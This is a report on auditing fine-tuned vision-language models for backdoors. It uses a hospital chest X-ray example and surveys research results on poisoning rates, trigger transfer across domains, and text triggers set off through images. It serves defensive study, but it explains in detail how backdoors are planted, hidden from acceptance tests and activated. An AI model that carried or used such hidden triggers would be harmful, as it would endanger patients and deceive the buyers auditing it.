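# Detecting backdoors in fine-tuned vision-language models bought from third parties

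## What is a backdoor in a fine-tuned vision-language model, and what can an auditor see?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together. Given a photograph and a question about it, a generative VLM writes an answer. Training a VLM from scratch is expensive, so organisations commonly fine-tune a public base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own field. They often pay an outside supplier to do this. The supplier, or anyone with access to the supplier's data, can use fine-tuning to give the model a hidden rule, so that it behaves normally except when a particular mark appears in the image or a particular phrase appears in the text. Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor, or sometimes a trojan. In this setting, an audit is an attempt by someone other than the supplier to find out whether the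 delivered model contains a backdoor.

Suppose a hospital buys a VLM that a contractor has tuned to describe chest X-rays. The contractor started from a public base model, trained it on X-rays and written reports from its own collection, and delivered a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The hospital tests the model on 2,000 X-rays that its radiologists have already read, finds no dangerous error, and accepts it. But somebody on the contractor's side has planted a rule that makes the model report a healthy chest whenever a small grey square appears in one corner of the image. The hospital's test did not trigger the rule because none of the 2,000 X-rays has the square.

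Researchers have demonstrated parts of this scenario in the laboratory. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports planting backdoors in clinical language models, which read patients' notes to support decisions, and in image-to-text VLMs without access to their original training data. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service as documented cases of real-world poisoning. All of those systems kept learning from public input after release, and none was a fine-tuned model that a customer had bought.

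### What the contractor can change

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on generative VLMs, gives the standard description of these models, which usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors that summarise its content. A projector, often a very small network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the image and text vectors as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. Because the projector puts image patches in the same vector space as words, called the shared embedding space, an image might be able to trigger a backdoor planted through text.

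A CLIP-type model outputs a similarity score rather than text. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a vector, and they are trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption land close together in a shared space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To classify an X-ray, the user scores the image against "a chest X-ray with pneumonia" and "a healthy chest X-ray" and picks the description with the higher score. A backdoor in such a model produces a wrong match, whereas a backdoor in a generative model can produce any text the attacker chooses. Many generative VLMs take their vision encoder from a CLIP-type model, so the hospital's contractor may be passing on a part that it did not make and never inspected.

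Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while other methods change few or none. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to some of them. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With r = 8, the contractor trains 65,536 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. A contractor may also train only the projector, or use prompt tuning, which changes no weights and learns a few vectors to place in front of every input. These vectors act like an instruction but can't be read as words. An auditor who compared a prompt-tuned model's weights with the base model's would find no difference, and would have to examine the learned vectors.

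Experiments in *BackdoorVLM* show that even a small adapter can hold a backdoor. With a patch in the image as the trigger and 5% of the training examples poisoned, the attack made the model refuse to answer on 99.8% of triggered inputs when only the vision encoder was tuned, 99.6% when only the language model was tuned, and 99.5% with LoRA on the language model and projector. A subtler attack, which swaps one concept for another inside an otherwise fluent answer, was harder to plant. It succeeded 41.4% of the time when only the vision encoder was tuned and 82.3% of the time with LoRA. The comparison did not include tuning the projector alone or learned prompts alone, so the danger in those cases is inferred from the other results.

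What an auditor can find also depends on how much of the process the contractor controlled. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) considers fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads data and a provider trains the model. In that setting, the uploaded data is poisoned but the provider trains the model honestly. The hospital can assume less, because its contractor chose both the data and the training procedure. A contractor who can alter the procedure does not have to leave a distinct set of poisoned examples for an auditor to find.

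### BadNets and the basic terms

The idea is older than VLMs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the computing power to train an image classifier, sends the job to an outside trainer, and accepts the model if its accuracy on held-back validation images reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer must return a model that reaches that level but, on inputs with some secret property, answers differently from an honestly trained one.

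Both were easy to meet. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on it. With a yellow square as the sticker, the model's average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, and it misclassified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Validation could not have caught the backdoor because, as they point out, the validation set contains only clean images.

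In that experiment, the sticker is the *trigger*, which is the image pattern, text string, or combination of the two that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the *target*, the output the attacker wants. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that contain both the trigger and the target. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target.

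Generative models give attackers many more possible targets. The benchmark tests five. In the hospital example, the model could refuse to describe the X-ray, describe it correctly but append a sentence of the attacker's, drop its safety rules (a jailbreak), write "clear lungs" instead of "fluid", or describe a different image entirely. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, or about 200 examples in a training set of 20,000, attacks that used text in the trigger passed 90% ASR on most of these targets.

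An ASR means little without the rate at which the same output appears when no trigger is there. On the jailbreak test in *BackdoorVLM*, one attack with an image patch scored 32.3%, but the original model gave the forbidden kind of answer 35.6% of the time before any tuning, so the score doesn't show that the attack worked. Ordinary quality scores can also mislead a buyer, by making a backdoored model look better than the original. Backdoored versions of that model scored about 126 on a standard captioning measure, compared with 106 for the original, mostly because tuning had changed the style of the captions.

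### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model trained without a backdoor gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe these as bugs in non-malicious models. Such bugs make backdoors harder to identify. If an auditor searches hard for a pattern that makes the hospital's model write "healthy chest" and finds one, the pattern might be the contractor's trigger or a weakness that the public base model shares.

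Prompt injection happens entirely at the time of use. An application combines its own trusted instructions with outside material, and the model follows an instruction contained in that material. For example, a scanned referral letter might include a line with the instruction to report no findings. The model acts on what the words mean, and no one needs to have tampered with its training, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be meaningless.

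Vassilev and colleagues place ordinary errors outside their taxonomy because no adversary is involved, but they are much harder to separate from backdoors than the definitions suggest. If most of the healthy patients in the contractor's collection came from one clinic, whose machine prints a small grey square in the corner of each image, the model may learn by accident the same rule that the attacker in the example wanted. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether anyone intended the rule, and the result for a patient is the same either way. An audit that reports "this mark makes the model miss disease" is therefore useful even if nobody can ever say who was to blame.

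### What the auditor holds

How much an auditor can find out depends first on what the supplier provides. The table lists four levels of access, each including everything in the level above it.

| Access | What it adds | Question it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending images and prompts, reading the answers | Does the model misbehave on the inputs we tried? |
| Weights | Reading the model's internal signals, tuning a copy, searching by optimisation for a trigger (trigger inversion) | Is there a pattern that makes this model misbehave across many inputs? |
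| Weights and base model | Comparing the delivered model with its starting point | What did the tuning change, and does the job explain the change? |
| Training data and logs as well | Inspecting examples, retraining from the records | Are there poisoned examples, and do the records account for the delivered weights? |

People disagree about how much the lowest level of access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access, usually called black-box access, should be the required minimum, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to the internals, and to documents and data about how the developer built the system, allows far more scrutiny. Both positions are reasonable for most defects, but the second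 is much stronger for backdoors, because query results show only how the model behaves on the inputs someone sends, which may not include the trigger.

If a model makes no dangerous errors on the hospital's 2,000 test X-rays, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below roughly 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to X-rays drawn the same way as the test set, and the attacker adds a square to the image. Testing 20,000 ordinary X-rays without a dangerous error would make the bound ten times lower, but it still wouldn't cover X-rays with the square.

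With the weights, the auditor can work backwards from the model's behaviour instead of guessing at inputs. Having the base model as well helps to separate what the contractor introduced from what was already there, but the comparison assumes that the base is clean (an *anchor model*). If the base also carries the backdoor, both models behave alike and the comparison won't reveal it. The auditor can use the training data and logs to see how the model was trained, but only as far as the records, which the contractor keeps, are complete and true.

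Papers define these levels of access differently. Bucknall and colleagues use "white-box" for access to a model's weights, activations (the internal signals it computes) and gradients (the directions in which small changes would move its output), and "outside-the-box" for access to code, documentation and data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also includes the source code and training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data. A hospital that reads "white-box audit" on a report therefore can't tell what the auditor saw without a list of the files.

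### Two ways for a domain shift to mislead an audit

A domain shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. It can interfere with an audit at two separate points.

A trigger can stop working when the test images differ from those used to plant it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, planted triggers using pictures that an image generator had redrawn in an Expressionist style, then tried them on ordinary photographs. A small patch rarely worked on the photographs, but a pattern blended across the whole picture worked almost every time. Such failures sometimes help the defender, but they can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the contractor planted the grey square using X-rays from the same model of scanner the hospital uses, and the auditor tests on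 a public collection from other machines. The auditor could guess the trigger exactly, see no effect, and pass a model whose backdoor would work in the hospital.

The shift can also make a detector less reliable when the audited model is unlike those on which its designers tuned it. One detector, BYE, looks for training examples on which the model's attention to the image concentrates in one spot, as it tends to around a trigger patch. Liu and colleagues report that BYE does worse on recent VLMs, and argue that it misses triggers spread over the whole image. They were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to look for BYE's failures. Vassilev and colleagues had no such reason, and they describe a similar problem across the field, where most backdoor defences were built for an older family of image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

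Both failures end in a report of "nothing found", but they need different tests. Trying the detector on a wider range of models does not make the auditor's X-rays more representative.

### Finding one, removing one, showing that there is none

To show that a model has a backdoor, an auditor needs one trigger that reliably produces the target behavior across many inputs, and evidence that the effect is not an ordinary weakness of the base model. This evidence is valid even if the method used to find the trigger usually fails.

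Removing a backdoor means changing the model, such as by cutting out suspect parts or training it further on clean data. The hospital could do this as a precaution even if it had found no backdoor, but it would be hard to know whether the removal had worked. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than an equivalent model without a backdoor, and 61.6% when the signs carried the original trigger stickers. The stickers lowered the other model's score by only 2.5 points. Retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it, and the experimenters could measure the remaining effect only because they already had the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors survived both a buyer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

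To show that a model has no backdoor, an auditor would have to rule out every possible trigger, whether in images, in text or in the two together. A search cannot return that kind of result, and it is doubtful that any audit can establish it in general. If a detector finds nothing in the hospital's model, it has ruled out at most the kinds of trigger it can recognise, in models similar to those its designers tested it on.

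## Does a trigger still work on images and questions unlike those it was planted with?

Liang and colleagues, whose test with Expressionist pictures came up earlier, tried ten older attacks on data unlike the data used to plant the triggers. How well the attacks worked depended on the kind of trigger and on which part of the data had changed.

### Planted on paintings, tested on photographs

The study's main model was OpenFlamingo, an open generative VLM from 2023, fine-tuned to caption images. Every attack aimed to make the model mention a banana in its caption. The study used six altered copies of the training data. For two of them, an image generator redrew the pictures, in an Expressionist style for one and in a cold, muted style that the paper calls Realism for the other. For the other four, a language model lengthened or shortened the questions or the answers. The study planted triggers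 with the altered data and tested them on COCO and Flickr30K, two public collections of everyday photographs with captions. This setup represents an attacker who plants a trigger with unusual data in a model that is later used on ordinary data.

To measure each shift, they used a CLIP-type model to score how well each image matched its text before and after the change. They compared the two sets of scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was about 0.60 for both image styles, lower for rewritten questions, and lowest for rewritten answers.

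The table shows how often the six attacks with an image trigger worked on COCO photographs when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. In the columns headed 98%, the remaining 2% of the training data came from the original, unaltered set.

| Trigger | 98% Expressionist | 100% Expressionist | 98% Realism | 100% Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (faint pattern over the whole image) | 97.85% | 99.20% | 98.74% | 98.42% |
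| DualKey (optimised patch plus words in the question) | 99.34% | 97.36% | 1.24% | 39.94% |
| LowFrequency (smooth change across the image) | 76.72% | 51.48% | 66.90% | 1.00% |
| InputAware (pattern computed for each image) | 33.25% | 32.70% | 3.10% | 7.50% |
| BadNets (small patch) | 87.56% | 7.68% | 44.50% | 14.32% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.98% | 0.84% | 1.04% | 0.86% |

Ordinary testing would not distinguish the model in the first row from the one in the last, because after training on fully restyled data, all the models had nearly the same captioning score on clean COCO photographs, between 81.8 and 84.0. The WaNet figures may show no effect, since COCO includes photographs of bananas and a clean model would mention them too.

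When the training set contained only Expressionist pictures, the small patch worked on 7.68% of photographs. With 2% of ordinary pictures mixed in, it worked on 87.56%. Liang and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image drove the model's answer. In the model trained only on Expressionist pictures, the patch still set off the backdoor on pictures of that style. On photographs, it drew some of the model's attention, but the rest of the scene drew more. An auditor who had only photographs would therefore have seen little of the backdoor, even though it was intact.

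Individual figures in these results may be unreliable. DualKey's success rate was 91.20% with 80% Realism data, 1.24% with 98% and 39.94% with 100%. No simple account of domain shift explains that pattern, and the tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs. Liang and colleagues attribute the worse results under Realism to a greater mismatch with the original data, but their own measure gives the two styles nearly equal values, 0.604 and 0.597. The difference between Blended and the small patch is much more reliable, because it is very large and appears in both styles and on both test collections.

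### A score for generalisation, and some errors in it

Liang and colleagues summarise each result in a score that they call ASR-G. If S is the attack success rate on the attacker's kind of data and T the rate on the user's, their formula is

ASR-G = min[1 + (S − T) / max(S, T), 1].

The score should be near 1 when an attack carries over well and near 0 when it does not, but the formula gives any attack that weakens a 1, the best possible score. For example, when an attack falls from S = 96% to T = 7.68%, the fraction is 0.92 and the sum is 1.92, which the cap reduces to 1. The same formula appears in both the preprint and the published conference paper.

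The scores in the paper's tables are still sensible because they fit a different formula. The small patch's score of 0.08 after the Expressionist shift matches the formula with S and T swapped in the numerator, which reduces to T/S, capped at 1. One score doesn't fit this formula either. A text attack with a success rate of 13.44% has a score of 0.01, which would require a success rate far above 100% on the attacker's data.

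Several averages are also wrong. The paper's headline result is that a redesigned trigger, MABA, raises the average score of the small patch from 0.318 to 0.682 across three models and two styles. The averages of the printed cells are 0.267 and 0.612. That makes the gain 34.5 points instead of 36.4, so the conclusion survives. The average does hide an exception, though. On BLIP-2, another VLM from 2023, the plain patch scored 0.94 under one of the two styles and MABA only 0.21. (Which style is unclear, because the column headings seem to be the wrong way round when compared with the paper's other results.)

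Even a correct ASR-G is the wrong measure for a buyer. An attack that works on 20% of the attacker's images and 20% of the user's scores 1.0, while one that drops from 100% to 60% scores only 0.6 but succeeds three times as often on the user's images. An audit report should give T itself and the data used to measure it.

The abstract's claim that MABA has a 97% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.2% needs care, because the body of the paper applies "up to 97%" to all the attacks in that test, including the old ones. In the detailed results for COCO, LowFrequency succeeded 76.52% of the time, the small patch 81.32%, Blended 99.48%, and a version of MABA that also uses the question 99.98%. The training set was a mixture of 350,000 examples from several sources, so 0.2% is 700 poisoned examples. When all the training pictures were Expressionist, the patch succeeded only 7.68% of the time,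 at a poisoning rate 25 times as high. The two experiments differ in more than one way, but variety in the training data seems to have helped the attacker far more than the number of poisoned examples did. A contractor who has good reasons to tune a model on varied data may therefore also make a backdoor work on a wider range of inputs.

### Changing the questions and answers

Text triggers were much less sensitive. When the training questions were longer or shorter than the test questions, five of the six text attacks still worked on at least 96.9% of Flickr30K examples. Most of these attacks insert rare strings or an out-of-place sentence, which stand out in a question of any length. The exception was StyleBkd, which rewrites the whole question to sound like Shakespeare and uses that style as the trigger instead of a fixed string. It worked on 13.44% of examples after training on expanded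 questions and 23.52% after training on shortened ones.

Rewriting the answers did even less damage, and on COCO it generally raised the success rates. WaNet, which had failed after both image shifts, succeeded on more than 96% of Flickr30K examples whether the training answers were made longer or shorter. This surprised Liang and colleagues, but it is roughly what one would expect if the trigger depends on the rest of the input, because the images and questions stayed the same. Not every attack benefited. InputAware succeeded on 78.81% of Flickr30K examples after training on longer answers but only 26.11% after training on shorter ones, and StyleBkd stayed below 5% in both cases.

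Whether a trigger is present can also depend on the question. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between the text and the image. The backdoored model answers correctly when a question mentions red and the picture shows a red bus, but the backdoor activates when the question mentions red and the curtain in the picture is white. Most of the models with triggers about objects lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on questions that matched their images. An auditor who tested only matching questions would never set off this backdoor, however many images the test included. Users sometimes ask questions with false premises, so a test set needs some too.

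### Why some triggers carry over

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a trigger generalises better when it is distinctive and does not depend on a particular model or the statistics of a particular dataset. Blended and the rare text strings fit this explanation well. WaNet and LowFrequency fit it too, because they alter properties of the image itself and lose the most effectiveness when those properties change.

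The small patch doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is the same for every image and doesn't depend on the model, yet it failed to carry over. The strings made by GCG don't fit well either, because an optimiser finds them using the model's own gradients, yet they carried over almost perfectly. Liang and colleagues explain both results by how conspicuous the trigger is. They may be right, but they give no measure of conspicuousness that an auditor could apply before knowing whether a trigger carries over.

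Their second explanation is that the trigger competes with the rest of the input for influence over the answer. If the model relies less on the ordinary content, the trigger dominates in many settings. A pattern over the whole picture interferes with everything else in it, whereas a small patch leaves the scene untouched. The attention maps for the patch are consistent with this, as are comparisons of image–text similarity for four of the attacks after the answer shift. In three attacks that had gained, clean examples lost more similarity than triggered ones, while StyleBkd showed the opposite. This explanation is the more plausible of the two, but the evidence is a correlation in a handful of attacks. Neither explanation would let an auditor predict whether an unknown trigger works on a given hospital's X-rays.

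### From one photograph collection to another

A realistic attacker might have a finished model and ordinary photographs, but none of the data used to train the model. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*. Their attack, VLOOD, uses 3,000 image–text pairs from a different public dataset and 3,000 poisoned copies of those pairs. They planted backdoors with Flickr8k and tested them on COCO, and planted others with COCO and tested them on Flickr8k and Flickr30K. They did the same in both directions between two datasets of questions about images. The trigger was meant to make the model insert a fixed sentence into an otherwise normal answer.

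On BLIP-2, VLOOD's success rate was between 99.7% and 99.9% for captions and about 98% for questions. On MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two other VLMs from 2023, it was 99.9%. But a plain BadNets patch also scored at least 99% in all these tests. These results don't conflict with the patch's failure on OpenFlamingo, because moving between collections of everyday photographs is evidently a much milder shift than redrawing every picture. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports lower figures for the patch on BLIP-2, from 70.9% on Flickr8K to 94.7% on COCO, with Blended at 100% throughout. Blended also outperformed the patch in Liang and colleagues' tests.

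VLOOD hides the backdoor better than the plain patch attack, which damaged the model. After the plain attack, the model's captions for clean Flickr8k images scored 50.0 on a standard quality measure, against 113.5 for a model without a backdoor, and on COCO it inserted the attacker's sentence into 32.8% of captions for images with no trigger. A buyer's acceptance test would catch both faults. VLOOD adds a penalty for departing from the original model on clean inputs and adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training. With these additions, the score on clean Flickr8k images was 115.0 and the sentence never appeared without the trigger. So a supplier who plants a backdoor using the wrong data doesn't necessarily cause visible damage.

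TrojVLM, an earlier attack that Lyu presents alongside VLOOD, also tries to keep the rest of the caption accurate. It adds little evidence about domain shift, since Lyu and colleagues describe VLOOD as the first attack on VLMs to use out-of-distribution data.

Liang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of tunable parameters as a defence. When they tuned only 3 million parameters of LLaVA, another open VLM, compared with about a billion in OpenFlamingo, none of the attacks exceeded a 3.2% success rate. But this isn't a reliable protection for buyers, because the small adapters in *BackdoorVLM* easily held backdoors, and Lyu and colleagues backdoored BLIP-2 while keeping its image encoder and language model frozen.

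### Everyday objects as triggers

The image triggers in these experiments are all digital alterations. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used objects that a car's camera might see as triggers, namely a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. They wanted each object to make the model advise sudden braking or acceleration. They took 3,000 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and had an image editor add the object to each. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on both the edited frames and the originals.

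On 1,000 further frames edited in the same way, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 57.1% to 89.5%, depending on the model, object and target. The models gave the dangerous advice on at most 3.7% of unedited frames. Another test used real photographs, some taken by the researchers and some found online, but only with LLaVA-1.5 and three of the objects. When a person in the picture held a red balloon, the model advised sudden acceleration in 92 of 100 photographs (95% confidence interval about 85% to 96%). The backdoor therefore also worked with real balloons, at various distances and in different places, although it sometimes failed in cluttered scenes.

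The results for the cone and football are weaker evidence. Ni and colleagues used 25 photographs of each, but their reported rates include 65% and 70%, which are impossible with 25 photographs if each counts once.

An object of this kind helps the defender because it may already be in the test data. If the trigger in the hospital's model were a pacemaker instead of a grey square, some of the 2,000 X-rays would probably contain one. The errors might go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure but show up if the hospital broke its results down by visible features, such as implants, tubes and labels.

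### Which images should an auditor use?

A trigger can fail on a public collection of X-rays and still work in the hospital, so the audit set should include X-rays from the hospital's own machines, processed by its own software. Even small differences in processing may affect whether a trigger works. Liang and colleagues tested triggers on images with simulated faults. Blended succeeded at least 95% of the time under noise, blur, brightness changes and snow, while LowFrequency succeeded 50% of the time under blur and 3% under noise.

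The audit set should also include some of the contractor's training images, if the hospital can get them, because a trigger is most likely to work on the kind of image it was planted with, as the patch did on Expressionist pictures. If a trigger works on the contractor's X-rays but fails on the hospital's, the hospital still should not accept the model. A new scanner could make the hospital's images more like the contractor's, and an attacker who can submit a whole image can choose one on which the trigger works.

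Auditors should also take weak effects seriously. A search that accepts only triggers with a success rate of at least 90% would discard the patch that succeeded 7.68% of the time. But if the target almost never appears without the patch, an auditor who puts the patch on 38 photographs has a 95% chance of seeing the target at least once. The auditor would then run the same photographs without the patch to measure how often the target appears anyway, and try the patch on other kinds of image to see whether the effect grows.

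It is unclear how far these numbers apply to current models. The VLMs in the experiments on restyled and unfamiliar data date from 2023, and OpenFlamingo's language model had only about a billion parameters. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports high success rates on LLaVA even when neither the image nor the particular trigger appeared in training, though activation was weaker when the trigger could change each pixel only slightly. However, it doesn't repeat the test with restyled training data. A larger model that has seen more kinds of image might more easily separate a patch from the style of the picture around it. The patch's failure on photographs would then be a weakness of older models, and auditors could not rely on mismatched data to disable a trigger.

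## Can a trigger planted in text be set off by an image?

A backdoor triggered by an odd word in the question can still be a risk when the hospital's software sends every X-ray to the model with the same fixed question, so that no attacker can enter the word. In some generative VLMs, an attacker can get the same effect by altering the image, even if whoever planted the backdoor used only text.

### How an image can stand in for a word

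In the most common design of generative VLM, the language model processes the vectors for words and image patches as one sequence. It combines them through self-attention, in which each position draws information from other positions. Self-attention applies the same calculation to word and image-patch vectors.

Planting a text backdoor teaches the language model to give the target output when the trigger word's vector is in the sequence. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the vector's position and original modality hardly matter. If they are right, an image that produces a similar enough vector will have the same effect as the word, even when the question is clean and nobody has tampered with the vision encoder.

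They also offer a proof that such a picture exists, but it assumes that one can run the vision encoder and projector backwards, from any vector to an image, which they acknowledge is usually impossible in practice. Image and text vectors also tend to lie in separate parts of the shared space (the modality gap), so there may be no picture that yields a given word's vector exactly. Only experiments can show how close a picture can get to that vector, and how close it must be to set off the trigger.

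The argument doesn't apply to CLIP-type models, because their text encoder never receives the image's vectors. An image therefore can't trigger a backdoor confined to that encoder.

### Putting the word's vector among the image's vectors

Wang, Yang and colleagues first planted text backdoors in thirteen models from the LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3, Qwen-VL and Gemma-3 families. They fine-tuned the models with small LoRA adapters on 200 text prompts and copies of those prompts with the trigger added. The training examples contained no images, and the vision encoders did not change. They repeated this for sixteen combinations of four triggers and four target behaviors, including refusing to answer and insulting the user.

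In most of their tests, they overwrote 10% of the vectors that came from a photograph with the trigger's vector, then asked the model to describe the photograph. This skips the hard step of making a picture. The table shows how often the models refused when the trigger was a single invented word. The model in the last row has a different design.

| Model | Word in the question | Word's vector among the image's | No trigger |
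|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B | 100% | 99.5% | 71.5% |
| InternVL-3 1B | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| InternVL-3 2B | 100% | 100% | 24.5% |
| InternVL-3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL-3 14B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2-VL 2B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2-VL 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 100% | 82% |
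| Qwen-2.5-VL 7B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In six of the thirteen models, the inserted vectors raised the refusal rate by at least 75 percentage points. Three others refused every photograph even without a trigger, so the vectors couldn't raise their refusal rate any further, and no hospital would accept them. This fault probably comes from training on text alone. With one of the insult backdoors, Qwen-2.5-VL 3B insulted the user on 3.5% of untriggered prompts without an image, but on 78.1% with a plain black image.

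A careful supplier could prevent this by adding ordinary pictures to the training data. That might also teach the model to ignore the trigger's vector when it appears among the image's vectors, but the experiments didn't test this. The clearest evidence comes from models that never refused without the trigger, such as the two Gemma-3 models. Inserting a single vector made both refuse at least 99% of the time.

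The trigger's position seems to matter more than the hypothesis implies. When the trigger was a short phrase that always opened the question, the inserted vectors raised the refusal rate by more than 85 percentage points in three models but by two points or less in seven, one of which already refused every photograph without them. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B, the vectors cut the refusal rate from 58.5% to 1.5%.

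*Under the Skin* reports in its introduction that moving a trigger to the image improved the attack success rate by up to 330% in Gemma-3 4B. This figure seems to come from a backdoor whose trigger word worked on 18.5% of photographs when it was in the question, and on 80% when ten copies of its vector were among the image's vectors. So a text trigger that looks weak when an auditor tests it in text may be much stronger through the image, if an attacker can make an image with the right vectors.

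### What happened with real pictures

An attacker can't overwrite vectors inside the hospital's system and would have to alter the picture itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models, using 100 photographs for each and at most 500 search steps per photograph. They succeeded on five of the eight:

- LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B: all the photographs
- InternVL-3 2B: 83%
- InternVL-3 1B: 48%
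- InternVL-3 8B: 4%
- Gemma-3 4B with a refusal backdoor: 4%

They found no image that set off the backdoor in the two smaller LLaVA models or in Gemma-3 4B with an insult backdoor. The test included no Qwen model, so the evidence for Qwen-VL comes only from inserted vectors.

In LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, inserting vectors had set off the backdoor on every photograph, but the search failed to find a picture that would set it off. The language model responded to the vectors, so the obstacle must have been finding a picture that produced one. A longer search might have succeeded.

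Each photograph also needed its own alteration, whereas an attacker could put the same grey square on any X-ray. The experiments did not include the same search on a clean copy of each model, so some of the altered photographs may be ordinary adversarial examples. That seems unlikely to explain all the successes, because the search targeted the trigger word's vector, which should have no special effect in a clean model.

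The attacker in these tests knows the model's weights, the original trigger and the target. This rules out most outsiders, but the hospital's contractor would know all three. The contractor would also need to get an altered image file into the hospital's system, and the tests don't show whether the alterations would survive any resizing or compression on the way.

The study covered only triggers planted in text and set off by images. Setting off an image trigger with text may well be harder, because text can supply only the fixed vectors of the model's vocabulary, while small changes to a picture can shift its vectors gradually.

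### Would existing checks notice?

Wang, Yang and colleagues describe conventional defences, including weight audits of a single modality, as ineffective in their introduction, but they tested no backdoor detector. An auditor who compared only the vision encoder with the base model's would find no difference. Comparing the whole model with its base would reveal a change on the language side, where the LoRA adapters were applied, but would not by itself show whether that change was a backdoor or ordinary tuning.

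A model's design may give some protection. Llama-3.2 uses cross-attention, so image information enters through separate layers instead of joining the sequence of words. Inserted vectors had no effect on it with any of eight backdoors, even when they replaced 90% of the image's vectors. But four of the backdoors worked on less than a fifth of photographs even when the trigger was in the question, so only the other four provide much evidence about whether an image can set off the trigger. The results come from one model, and the study calls them preliminary. A hospital can't convert a finished model to cross-attention, but it can ask which design the contractor used.

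A second study found that backdoors crossed between modalities more reliably when the attacker prepared the model for it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, consider a supplier who provides only the connector (another name for the projector), while the buyer gets the encoder and the language model from their official sources. The attacker uses a single example from one modality and 49 variants of it to train the connector so that one small region of the shared space leads to the target. Altered inputs from other modalities can then reach the same region.

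Most of the cross-modal attacks on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, two models that accept several modalities, succeeded more than 95% of the time. The models never produced the target on clean inputs. Unlike the attacks in *Under the Skin*, these began with a component the attacker had prepared for the purpose, which may explain the higher success rates.

The study also tested tuning the projector alone, which *BackdoorVLM* did not. A projector is small (about 21 million parameters in LLaVA-1.5, far below 1% of the language model), but it can evidently hold a backdoor. The poisoned projectors' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those of benign projectors. This is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two benign projectors are to each other, but an auditor shouldn't expect a poisoned one to look very different.

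### Text triggers are easier to plant

An attacker has a reason to plant a backdoor in one modality and set it off through another. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that text backdoors are easier to plant because suppliers usually leave the vision encoder unchanged during tuning. They also argue that images are easier to use during an attack, since an odd word in a question may attract attention.

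*BackdoorVLM* supports the first half of this argument. The benchmark compared three text attacks, five image attacks and four that use both, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, all three text attacks made both models refuse at least 99.9% of triggered inputs. A small patch of visual noise, placed at random in the image, made LLaVA refuse 0% of triggered inputs and Qwen 5.2%.

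Image triggers can still be effective. Blended, the faint pattern over the whole image, reached 97.3% on LLaVA and 64.3% on Qwen at the same poisoning rate. The patch also worked almost every time in the benchmark's adapter tests, which used a 5% poisoning rate. A contractor who controls all the training data can easily poison 5% of it, so an auditor has no reason to skip small patches.

### When the trigger has two parts

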